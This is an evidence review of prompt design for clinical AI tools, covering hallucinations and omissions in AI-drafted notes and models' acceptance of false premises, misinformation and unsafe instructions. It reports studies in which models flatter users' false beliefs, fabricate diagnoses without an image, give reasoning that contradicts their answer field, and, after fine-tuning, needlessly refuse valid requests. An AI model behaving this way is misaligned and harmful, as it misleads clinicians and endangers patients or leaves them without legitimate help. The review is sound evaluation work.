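Dangerous errors can be almost as stable as correct answers. Wind and colleagues scored stability from 0 to 100, where 100 means every sample chose the same option. Without reference texts, correct answers averaged 94.9 and wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient averaged 87.8, too small a gap to separate them reliably. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which used general questions and documents, between 39% and 99% of the prompts that led to hallucinations produced answers that all meant the same thing. Word probabilities often still gave some warning in these cases, but most commercial vendors do not release them.

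Wang and colleagues tried to catch wrong answers that every run agreed on. Their software searches for evidence against the agreed answer, adds it to the prompt and asks the question eight more times. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%, so most wrong answers did not change. The researchers combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. For exam questions on which every run agreed, the combined rule accepted fewer than six in ten answers, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

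## Prompts for drafting from a conversation or record

Rerunning a prompt cannot correct an error the model makes every time, but changing the prompt sometimes can. In published tests, better drafting prompts have clearly reduced omissions. The evidence that they reduce hallucinations is much weaker, and some changes that made notes more complete also led models to add things nobody had said.

### Change one instruction and rerun the same cases

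A hospital that can edit a tool's standing instruction or note template can test a revision as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of consultations or records and generate drafts with the current prompt.
2. Run the current prompt again. The difference between the two error counts shows how much of any later change could be chance.
3. Change one instruction, keep the model and settings the same, and generate new drafts from the same cases.
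4. Have the same reviewers count hallucinations and omissions in all the drafts, without knowing which prompt produced which. Their own instruction must also stay the same, because changing it can alter the count dramatically.
5. Try the best prompt on cases that nobody looked at while revising it.

Omissions need to be counted as well as hallucinations, because a note can avoid hallucinations by leaving information out. Users also notice omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

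Using an AI judge to do the count is risky. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automated search for a better judging prompt, which expanded the instruction from 564 characters to 3,183. The longer prompt contained sensible advice about doses, certainty and negative findings, but it was no better at separating complete notes from notes with omissions. The gap between the judge's average scores for the two groups was 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.029 for the original prompt.

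### CREOLA: 18 configurations

Asgari and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports the most detailed test of drafting prompts. It describes CREOLA, a platform on which doctors mark errors in AI-generated notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and they started from the prompts in that product.

The team tested 18 configurations, each on 25 primary care consultations, using GPT-4 at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. Senior clinicians at the company settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

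| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors in total | 84 | 286 |

The two percentages understate the difference because transcripts have far more sentences than notes. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

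The 1.47% is an average across good and bad configurations, so it is not the error rate for any one prompt or product. In one configuration, clinicians wrote the notes, and in another, the model revised a deliberately faulty note.

### What helped, and what made things worse

The table compares three configurations on the same 25 consultations. The figure of seven minor hallucinations comes from Asgari and colleagues' preprint.

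| Configuration | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt, with detailed headings and style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| Extracting facts before writing the note | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |

Major hallucinations fell from four to one with the revised prompt, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good, chance alone would split five errors at least this unevenly, in either direction, in about 38% of tests. Total hallucinations fell only from nine to eight. The fall in omissions, from 138 to 84, is much more convincing evidence of improvement.

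The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but the revised prompt differed from the earlier one in many ways, so nobody can tell from this comparison which change mattered. The new prompt described what belonged under each heading and told the model to mark the status of a problem as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. It also added rules to include important negative findings, preserve quantities, record whether the patient had drug allergies, and list each medicine with its dose, frequency and indication. It dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death".

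In a second series of tests, the model had to fill in a fixed data format for a records system instead of writing free text. Adding almost the same style rules, along with clearer instructions about headings, reduced major omissions from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54. Total hallucinations went from four to three. Omissions fell sharply in both formats when the rules were added, so the rules probably caused much of the drop.

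The rules also address the kinds of errors the preprint describes. Its examples of major omissions involve a patient who said she had no allergies and another with chest pain who smoked two packs a day. A model summarising for brevity may treat "no allergies" as nothing to report, so a rule that specifically asks for allergy status should help.

Both sets of gains would probably be somewhat smaller for new patients, because the team revised its prompts after seeing the errors in these same 25 consultations.

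### Where the major errors fell

The plan section of the note contained 21% of the major hallucinations, more than any other section. One invented plan was to send a patient to the emergency department. These errors are especially dangerous because a colleague may act on the plan without reading the rest of the note.

Major omissions were distributed differently. About 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's history, medicines, allergies or social circumstances, and 10% the information and plan given to the patient. One note left out the instruction to call back the same day if a pregnancy test was positive. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 emergency visits, also suggests that different types of error tend to occur in different parts of a note. A reviewer with little time could check the plan for additions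 and the history for omissions, using the conversation as the reference.

About 30% of all hallucinations were negations, which are denials of something true. For example, a patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms." The rule about negative findings should therefore be limited to those that someone stated, because a broader rule could make the model more likely to invent them.

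### The comparison with human notes

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can achieve "sub-human clinical error rates". Their two best configurations had 0.32 and 0.12 hallucinations per note, and 3.4 and 2.2 omissions. They compare these rates with an estimate of one error and four omissions per clinician's note, which other researchers made using different rules.

A fairer comparison is with notes that members of the company's clinical team wrote from transcripts and that reviewers checked in the same way. These had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. That supports the claim about hallucinations, at least for clinicians writing from transcripts, but not the claim about omissions.

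### More complete notes, more invented plans

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) tested successive prompts on one simulated intensive care case. Two physicians divided the case into separate facts and checked how each draft handled them. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another model that the team later dropped.

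| Prompt | Claude: missing | Claude: unsupported | Other model: missing | Other model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed template | 31.6% | 0.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Plus a role and instructions to be thorough | 28.7% | 0% | 40.4% | 3.0% |
| Plus a section for orders and medicines | 16.9% | 0% | 31.7% | 2.3% |

Telling Claude to be thorough helped a little, but adding a section for orders and medicines and strengthening the instructions about the plan helped much more. The same request for thoroughness had the opposite effect on the other model, shortening its note from 751 words to 383. Some of this must be chance, because each prompt was tested with only one draft of one case. Even so, a prompt that works on one model needs retesting when the vendor switches to another.

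The drawback of the detailed template was that it listed most of the body's organ systems, and an empty heading can prompt a model to fill it. Models sometimes wrote plans for hormone or blood problems that nobody had discussed. One draft added, "No transfusion indicated at present, given stability." This may have been medically reasonable, but it recorded a decision the team had never made.

Longer notes showed a similar pattern. Verma and colleagues used the final prompt to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five cases. The newer model's notes were twice as long (1,094 words against 535). Missing facts fell from 21.6% to 9.3%, while unsupported facts rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. Only the fall in missing facts was statistically significant. The raters also knew which model had written each note. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off if the additions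 were harmless, but they would have twice as much text to check.

### "Leave out anything uncertain"

An instruction to leave out anything uncertain can increase omissions, for example when a patient says, "I take ramipril, I think it's five milligrams, it might be two and a half."

| Instruction | Likely draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None about uncertainty | "Ramipril 5 mg" | Hallucination: the patient did not confirm the dose |
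| Leave out anything uncertain | No mention of ramipril | Omission: the patient does take it |
| Record uncertainty as uncertainty | "Ramipril, patient unsure if 2.5 mg or 5 mg" | None |

The same problem arises when the uncertainty comes from the model itself. If a draft has ten doubtful statements, each with a 70% chance of being supported by the conversation, keeping them all leaves three hallucinations on average. Deleting them all removes those three but also seven supported statements. Assuming all seven are clinically relevant, deletion is worthwhile only if one hallucination does more harm than about 2.3 omissions (7/3).

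The break-even ratio follows the same formula as the penalty for wrong answers in a test, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is now the chance that a statement is supported. At p = 0.9 the ratio is 9, so deleting the statement makes sense only if an invention would be more than nine times as harmful as a gap. In Asgari and colleagues' data, hallucinations were about 2.6 times as likely as omissions to be major. If we take that as the ratio of harm, a model should leave out statements with less than about a 72% chance of being supported. This is only a rough guide, because models' estimates of their own reliability are imperfect and the harm depends on the fact (an invented allergy and a missing one can both be dangerous).

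None of these studies isolated the effect of an instruction to omit uncertain material, so the size of that effect is unknown. A hospital that wants to use such an instruction should compare omissions in drafts written with and without it.

### Splitting the task into steps

In the CREOLA test, asking a model to list the facts before writing the note increased every kind of error. One likely reason is that mistakes accumulate across the two steps. The model writes the note from the list, so it cannot restore a symptom the list leaves out and can repeat any invention the list contains.

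Extraction may work better when clinicians decide in advance what to look for. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions about heart failure, writes a summary from the answers, and links key details to the original documents. In a pilot, physicians with these summaries often reviewed charts more efficiently without losing accuracy. The study did not count errors as CREOLA did, so it does not show that the extraction step itself reduced them.

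*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts discharge summaries for newborns in intensive care in sections, each with its own prompt. If a section comes back empty, the software searches related parts of the record, such as nursing notes and caffeine treatment records for episodes of apnoea (pauses in breathing). The prompt for this second search tells the model not to invent doses, dates or measurements.

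Over 15 rounds of prompt revision, omissions fell from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient. An AI judge scored the summaries using the same model that wrote them, so the true number of omissions could be higher. The system also cut the source text for many sections to 8,000 characters, keeping the most recent entries. This could lose early events, though the team exempted medicines and feeding.

### Examples and highlights

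Many guides recommend showing the model a few good notes as examples, but real notes can teach it to add facts that are not in the conversation or record it receives. Real notes often contain such facts because the doctor knew more than the conversation or record shows.

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined 100 patient summaries that doctors wrote at discharge. Two senior medical students found 286 statements that the accompanying account of the hospital stay did not support. The researchers removed or replaced these statements, then compared new summaries for 20 patients made using the original examples with those made using the cleaned ones.

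| GPT-4 prompt | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Five original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Five cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| No examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples reduced the total from 14 hallucinations to eight, a difference that Hegselmann and colleagues call "only marginal". Leaving out the examples worked about as well and missed slightly fewer facts. Cleaning had a stronger effect on Llama 2, an open-weight model that the team trained further on 100 examples, reducing hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. Both models are now old, but a hospital should still check old letters against the text the model will receive before pasting them into a prompt, and it should also test the prompt with no examples.

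Training a model further may improve its drafts more than putting examples in the prompt. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a study of German-language notes, a smaller model with further training did better overall than larger models given four examples or none. However, the physicians who rated the notes often disagreed with each other.

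Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues (2025) tested a change to the source text in *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*. They used software to highlight clinical phrases in 15 notes from heart patients, then asked GPT-4o for a short structured summary of each note with and without highlights. For the highlighted notes, they also told it to focus on the highlighted text. The summaries of highlighted notes included 96% of the important information, 8% more than the summaries of plain notes. They had information under the wrong heading twice, compared with eight times for plain notes. The number of errors was similar, with two for highlighted notes and three for plain notes.

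The result is promising for omissions, but a doctoral student in computer science did the rating, and the notes averaged only 320 words. The software also relied on a list of heart-related phrases, so a hospital would need a suitable list for each specialty. The instruction to focus on highlights could make the model omit anything not on the list.

### Asking the model to check its work

In self-critique, the model reviews its own answer and rewrites it if it finds an error. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. It also tested a method that needs less computation, which adds one earlier mistake from a similar case, and its correction, to the prompt.

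In their self-critique, the model answered the question, looked for the most serious error in its answer, and stopped if it found none. Otherwise it received an example from a similar case and wrote a new answer. It then compared the two answers and kept the original if the new one seemed worse. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge marked correct.

| Model | Question alone | With a corrected mistake | Self-critique with an example |
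|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 49.7% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 92.0% | 93.4% |

The corrected mistake helped none of the models. Self-critique helped four of the five, and Liao and colleagues found statistically significant gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5 after adjusting for the judge's errors. Self-critique also roughly tripled the running time, for instance from 5 seconds to 17 for Qwen2.5. The researchers did not test self-critique without an example, so the gains may come from the combination of the two.

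These are small models, and an answer to a question is easier to check than a drafted note. In Oami and colleagues' test of data extraction, a similar request more than doubled one model's share of error-free outcome data, which also suggests that asking for a second look is worth trying. When the output is a note, testers should check whether the rewrite has deleted accurate facts along with invented ones.

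### A short drafting prompt

The left column below can serve as a starting prompt for a consultation. No study has tested the whole prompt, and where individual instructions have evidence, it comes from tests that changed several things at once.

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Draft a clinical note for the doctor to check. Use only the transcript. | Plausible: Asgari and colleagues' earlier and revised prompts both had such a rule, so its effect is unknown |
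| Use these headings: history, current medicines, allergies, examination, assessment, plan, medicines started, medicines stopped. | Fewer omissions with a section for orders and medicines, in Verma and colleagues' single case |
| Include important negative findings that someone stated, such as "no fever". | Part of the rules that accompanied fewer omissions in two CREOLA comparisons; "that someone stated" is an addition |
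| For each medicine, give the dose, frequency and reason. Keep quantities exactly as stated. | Part of the same rules |
| Record whether the patient has drug allergies. | Part of the same rules |
| Under examination, include only physical signs, not symptoms. | Part of the same rules |
| If the transcript does not give an allergy status, dose or examination, write "not stated". | Plausible |
| If a speaker was unsure, record the doubt. | Plausible |
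| Do not add a diagnosis, cause, test or follow-up that nobody mentioned. | Plausible: aimed at invented plans and causes |

Writing "not stated" matters most for allergies. If nobody discussed them, an instruction to record allergy status could lead the model to write "no known allergies". "Not stated" lets the doctor see that the information is missing and ask the patient. Asgari and colleagues used a similar phrase in both their earlier and revised prompts, and Singh and colleagues used one for empty sections, but neither team measured its effect separately. If the patient did mention an allergy, "not stated" is wrong, and reviewers should count it as an omission.

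The prompt leaves out two of the CREOLA rules, "ultra-concise" and "highly detailed", because they conflict. For a discharge summary, "record" replaces "transcript". Another plausible instruction for that case is to give both versions, with dates, when entries disagree. Warnings about false details in the source need separate testing.

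## Prompts for questions that contain false or missing information

Telling a model to use only the record gives no protection when the record is wrong. If a letter mentions a test that does not exist, or a doctor's question assumes something untrue, a model often treats the mistake as true in its answer. A short warning in the prompt can reduce this considerably, but the effect varies widely between models. Few researchers have counted how often such a warning makes a model doubt things that are true.

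### Why models accept false premises

Models learn to continue text in which an answer usually shares the assumptions of its question. For example, a case report that mentions a blood test interprets the result and rarely discusses whether the test exists. A model therefore tends to interpret a test mentioned in a prompt, even if the test is invented.

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Training for helpfulness strengthens this tendency, because human raters reward compliance as well as agreement. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for cases where the model can state the correct fact when asked directly, yet goes along with a request that contradicts it. Changing the prompt may be enough for a model that has already learned the fact, while a model that lacks it may need a reference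 text.

### A one-line warning

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, ran the best-known test of such a warning. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content, and physicians checked them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

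Six models answered under three conditions: default settings, a warning added to the prompt, and temperature zero. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as a single line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. The tests produced 5,400 outputs, and the researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

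| | Accepted the invention, no warning | Accepted the invention, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in a later test | 65% | 7.7% |

Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. This range evidently covers prompts without the warning, since GPT-4o's 23% with the warning falls below it. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results. Short cases led to slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

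The average error rate across the models fell by only a third, and they still accepted more than 40% of the invented details. Mount Sinai's announcement says the errors were cut "nearly in half", which is fair for GPT-4o but overstates the average drop.

The GPT-5 figures come from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). Without a warning, GPT-5 accepted more invented details than the older GPT-4o, but a single warning prompt eliminated almost 90% of GPT-5's errors. This fits the earlier finding that instructions can greatly change how often GPT-5-mini abstains. If the wording of the warning also changed between the two tests, that could explain part of the difference.

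Every case in the 2025 test contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. Only elaborating on the detail counted as an error, so a model that ignored it without comment would also have passed, although a good answer would have questioned it.

### Permission to refuse and a cue to recall facts

Chen and colleagues used requests that the models had enough knowledge to reject. They asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. Tylenol and acetaminophen, for example, are the same drug, so they have the same side effects.

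The test used 50 pairs of drug names, from very common drugs to rarer ones, on five models from 2023 and 2024. All five had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in an earlier test, but three still wrote the misleading letter for all 50 pairs.

The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. The first explicitly allowed the model to refuse a flawed request. The second told it to recall, before answering, how the brand and generic names were related.

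| Model | Refused, original prompt | Refused, both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94%, with the correct reason |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94%, with the correct reason |
| Llama3-70B | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama3-8B | 6% | 66% without explaining the flaw |

Permission to refuse, on its own, raised refusals to 62% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4 but barely changed them for the two Llama models. The recall cue alone helped GPT-4 and Llama3-8B most. The combination probably works because the cue leads the model to state the relevant fact before it writes the letter, and the permission makes refusal an acceptable response.

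To write a recall cue, someone has to know which fact the model should recall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this in advance for every mistake a user might make. A tool for drug questions could use a more general cue, such as an instruction to check whether any two drugs in the question are the same, but they did not test one.

Some newer products refuse this kind of request on their own. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards* (2026) tested six consumer chatbots and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt for false health content, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. But a product that refuses to write vaccine propaganda may still miss an honest mistake in a doctor's question, so a hospital should test how it handles both.

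### Fine-tuning and the valid requests it refused

Chen and colleagues also trained the two smallest models further, on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with good refusals. They then tested both on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. The training took less than an hour for Llama3-8B and would have cost under $10 in rented computing.

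To test whether the models now refused too often, the researchers gave them 20 valid requests. Ten were about real drug safety recalls, five about real government announcements, and five about made-up reasons for cancelling an event. GPT-4o-mini answered 15 of the 20 and Llama3-8B answered 12.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to excessive refusal, partly because the models explained each refusal by saying the request might be unrealistic. This conclusion seems too generous, because refusing a quarter or two fifths of valid requests would make most tools unusable, and an explanation does not help a pharmacist who needs a recall notice written. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rates are uncertain (roughly 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% to 64% for Llama3-8B). But the recall notices closely resemble the false letters the models had learned to refuse, so one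 would expect needless refusals there.

Both models kept almost the same scores on ten general and medical benchmarks, so a vendor who reported only those scores would have missed the problem. The researchers used the 20 valid requests to check the effect of fine-tuning, not of the two prompt additions, so there is no rate of needless refusals to compare with the 94% refusal rate.

### False claims inside hospital notes

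In February 2026, the Mount Sinai team published a later study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested models on false medical advice instead of invented terms. It covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. The false claims came from health myths on social media, simulated cases, and real discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms".

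HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of the basic prompts. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for social media. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026) reports that these prompts already told the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. Models therefore accepted nearly half of the false claims in hospital notes despite a general instruction to look for errors.

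Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between sources does not establish this, because the false claims differed. Social media myths are often well known, and training text contains many rebuttals of them, whereas each discharge note contained one subtle mistake among true statements. The simulated cases also count against Klang's conclusion, because the models accepted few of their false claims even though physicians had checked the cases for realism.

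The framing test in Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* is better evidence because it kept the claim the same and changed only the words around it. It presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. When the prompt added that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell to 11.9%. Only two of the ten framings raised acceptance overall. One warned of serious consequences if the reader ignored the claim, and the other began "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms the following statement". Hospital records contain many statements by senior clinicians, so a test should include false claims that a consultant appears to endorse.

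GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims, while the small Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The medically tuned models did consistently worse than the general ones. One of them, MediPhi, appeared to accept no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

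### Unsafe instructions

Sometimes the mistake in a prompt is an unsafe instruction. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), a typical case included a recommendation from the patient's chart to repeat blood tests within a week, followed by a request to reduce workload by not arranging them. Twenty models chose among four actions, two of them harmful. Some prompts also included a reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

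The reminder reduced harmful choices from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases based on real discharge recommendations, and from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented ones. An order from a superior had a much smaller effect. Without the reminder, it raised harmful choices from 14.3% under neutral wording to 16.0%.

The harmful actions were always options A and B, so a tendency to pick the first option could explain some of the harmful choices. As in the invented-test study, every case contained a conflict, so the results do not show how often the reminder would make a model escalate a safe request.

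*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. The researchers ran every combination ten times, and for 80.4% of them all ten runs gave the same category of response. Some of the others switched between safe and harmful choices, so someone who tests a reminder only once per case could misjudge its effect.

### Diagnoses without an image

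Missing information can produce the same kind of error as false information. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three models from the first half of 2026 to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole, without attaching an image. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, and most versions gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form with fields for diagnosis, confidence and reasoning, but could leave the diagnosis blank.

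*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models declined about 82% of the 11,700 requests and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. GPT-5.4 produced most of the invented diagnoses and named a disease in about half of its answers when the prompt described the patient. For 32-year-old Black patients with a supposed chest X-ray, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented anything.

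Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined, with one exception. When the user was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it declined in all 100, so a tester who tried only "skin lesion" would have concluded that Claude was safe. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4's inventions.

In 62 of those 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Someone reading the reasoning would see this appropriate caution, but software that copied only the diagnosis field into a record would leave it out. Testers should therefore check whichever part of the output the hospital's software will use. An ordinary program can also count the attachments before calling the model, which is safer than relying on the model to detect that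 one is missing.

An image can also lack the information needed for a diagnosis. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers covered the skin lesion in 200 pictures. The model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually a common skin cancer. The paper proposes telling the model to describe the lesion before it names a disease. Like the recall cue, this puts the relevant facts into the text before the answer.

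### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering can help a model detect a false premise, but the benefit is modest. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum, using about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that correctly rejected a false claim or agreed with a true one.

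| Model | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, reasoning | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 points on true ones, so some of its apparent improvement was probably just a greater tendency to disagree. Testing only false claims would not have shown this. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

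Each claim appeared in five versions, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it with citations. Even with reasoning, models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims in the most demanding version. The researchers read 240 answers in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning expressed doubt, which users would not see in products that hide the reasoning. Reasoning also led to fewer neutral answers, so the remaining mistakes sounded more certain.

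Only about 1,900 of the claims concerned health, and the models date from 2025. Evidence from medicine weakly supports the same conclusion. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026), reasoning models detected tampered clinical guidelines more often than standard models did (71.2% versus 57.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models sometimes rationalised the user's false belief instead of correcting it.

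### Asking whether the model is sure

Users often check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this kind of pressure on 60 Italian medical exam questions, each with either its real image or a blank one. When the user expressed doubt without giving a reason, models abandoned 62.5% of their answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank. When the user falsely claimed that others agreed on a different answer, the models abandoned 94.4% with the real image and 98.1% with the blank.

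Asking "Are you sure?" tends to make correct answers wrong, since 99 of the 100 answers that changed got worse. A model may also repeat its diagnosis when pressed without having been given any evidence for it. Models identified the image as blank in 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only four to six, and they answered those too when pressed.

None of these studies measured whether asking a model for a confidence score makes it reject more false premises. Vohra's form required a confidence score, and two of the three models still often invented diagnoses for some patients. The scores may help staff decide which answers to check, but a hospital would first need to compare them with actual errors on its own questions.

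### Test true and false premises together

A fair test of a warning pairs each false premise with a true one that looks similar.

| False or missing | True partner |
|---|---|
| A case with a raised "serum neurostatin" | The same case with raised neuron-specific enolase, a real tumour marker |
| A scan that shows a "cardiac spiral sign" | A scan that shows a Hampton hump, a real sign of damaged lung tissue |
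| "Why is acetaminophen safer than Tylenol?" | "Why is acetaminophen safer than ibuprofen for someone with a stomach ulcer?" |
| "What does this X-ray show?" with no image | The same question with the image |
| A letter about side effects that only the brand has | A letter about a real recall of one brand's contaminated batch |

The real items paired with the invented ones should include rare tests and recently approved drugs, because a warning is most likely to cause needless doubt about things that are rare or absent in the model's training data. Invented terms should also be checked for existing uses. Neurostatin, for instance, is the name of a molecule in brain research, although it is not a standard blood test. Newly invented terms are better than published ones, which may be in newer models' training data.

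When a question contains an invented term, any substantive elaboration on that term is wrong, so reviewers do not need to research a reference answer. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used invented terms in 45 of its 100 orthodontic questions and also graded errors by severity.

The tester runs every question several times with the warning and several times without it, then counts how often the model accepted a false premise and how often it needlessly challenged a true one. The tester sorts the needless challenges into two grades, because a brief query beside a full answer takes a few seconds of a clinician's time, while a refusal leaves the question unanswered.

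The two error rates cannot simply be added, because false premises are much rarer in practice than in a test. These figures are invented, and the last two rows assume that 1% of real questions contain a false premise.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| False premises accepted, out of 100 tested | 60 | 30 |
| True premises challenged, out of 100 tested | 2 | 12 |
| False premises accepted, per 1,000 real questions | 6 | 3 |
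| True premises challenged, per 1,000 real questions | 20 | 119 |

In the test, the warning reduces total errors from 62 to 42. In use, it prevents three errors and causes 99 needless challenges, or 33 for each error prevented. The general formula, where f is the share of real questions with a false premise, is:

needless challenges per error prevented = (rise in challenge rate ÷ fall in acceptance rate) × (1 − f)/f

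If f were 10% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 3 to 1. A hospital can estimate f from its medicines information archive. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) raises the same concern about general questions and reports that poor premise checking makes answers worse.

Most premises in real questions are true, so the test needs more questions with true premises than with false ones. If a tester sees no needless refusals in 50 true-premise questions, the rate of needless refusals could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 such questions, again with no needless refusals.

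The false claim should also appear at different points in the conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) separates questions that already contain the false claim from conversations in which the user raises it after a correct answer. In the second case, the tester counts how often the model abandons the correct answer. The matching control is a user who points out a real mistake, since a model that never changes its answer would be just as unhelpful.

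None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5's response to a warning shows how poorly one model's results predict the next model's. A reasonable prompt to test first is: "The question may contain mistakes. Check that each drug, test and condition exists and that the facts are consistent. If something is wrong or missing, point it out, then answer as much as you safely can. Otherwise, answer normally." The first sentence resembles the Mount Sinai warning, the second is a general form of the recall cue, and the third allows the model not to comply in full. The last is meant to limit needless doubt but is untested.

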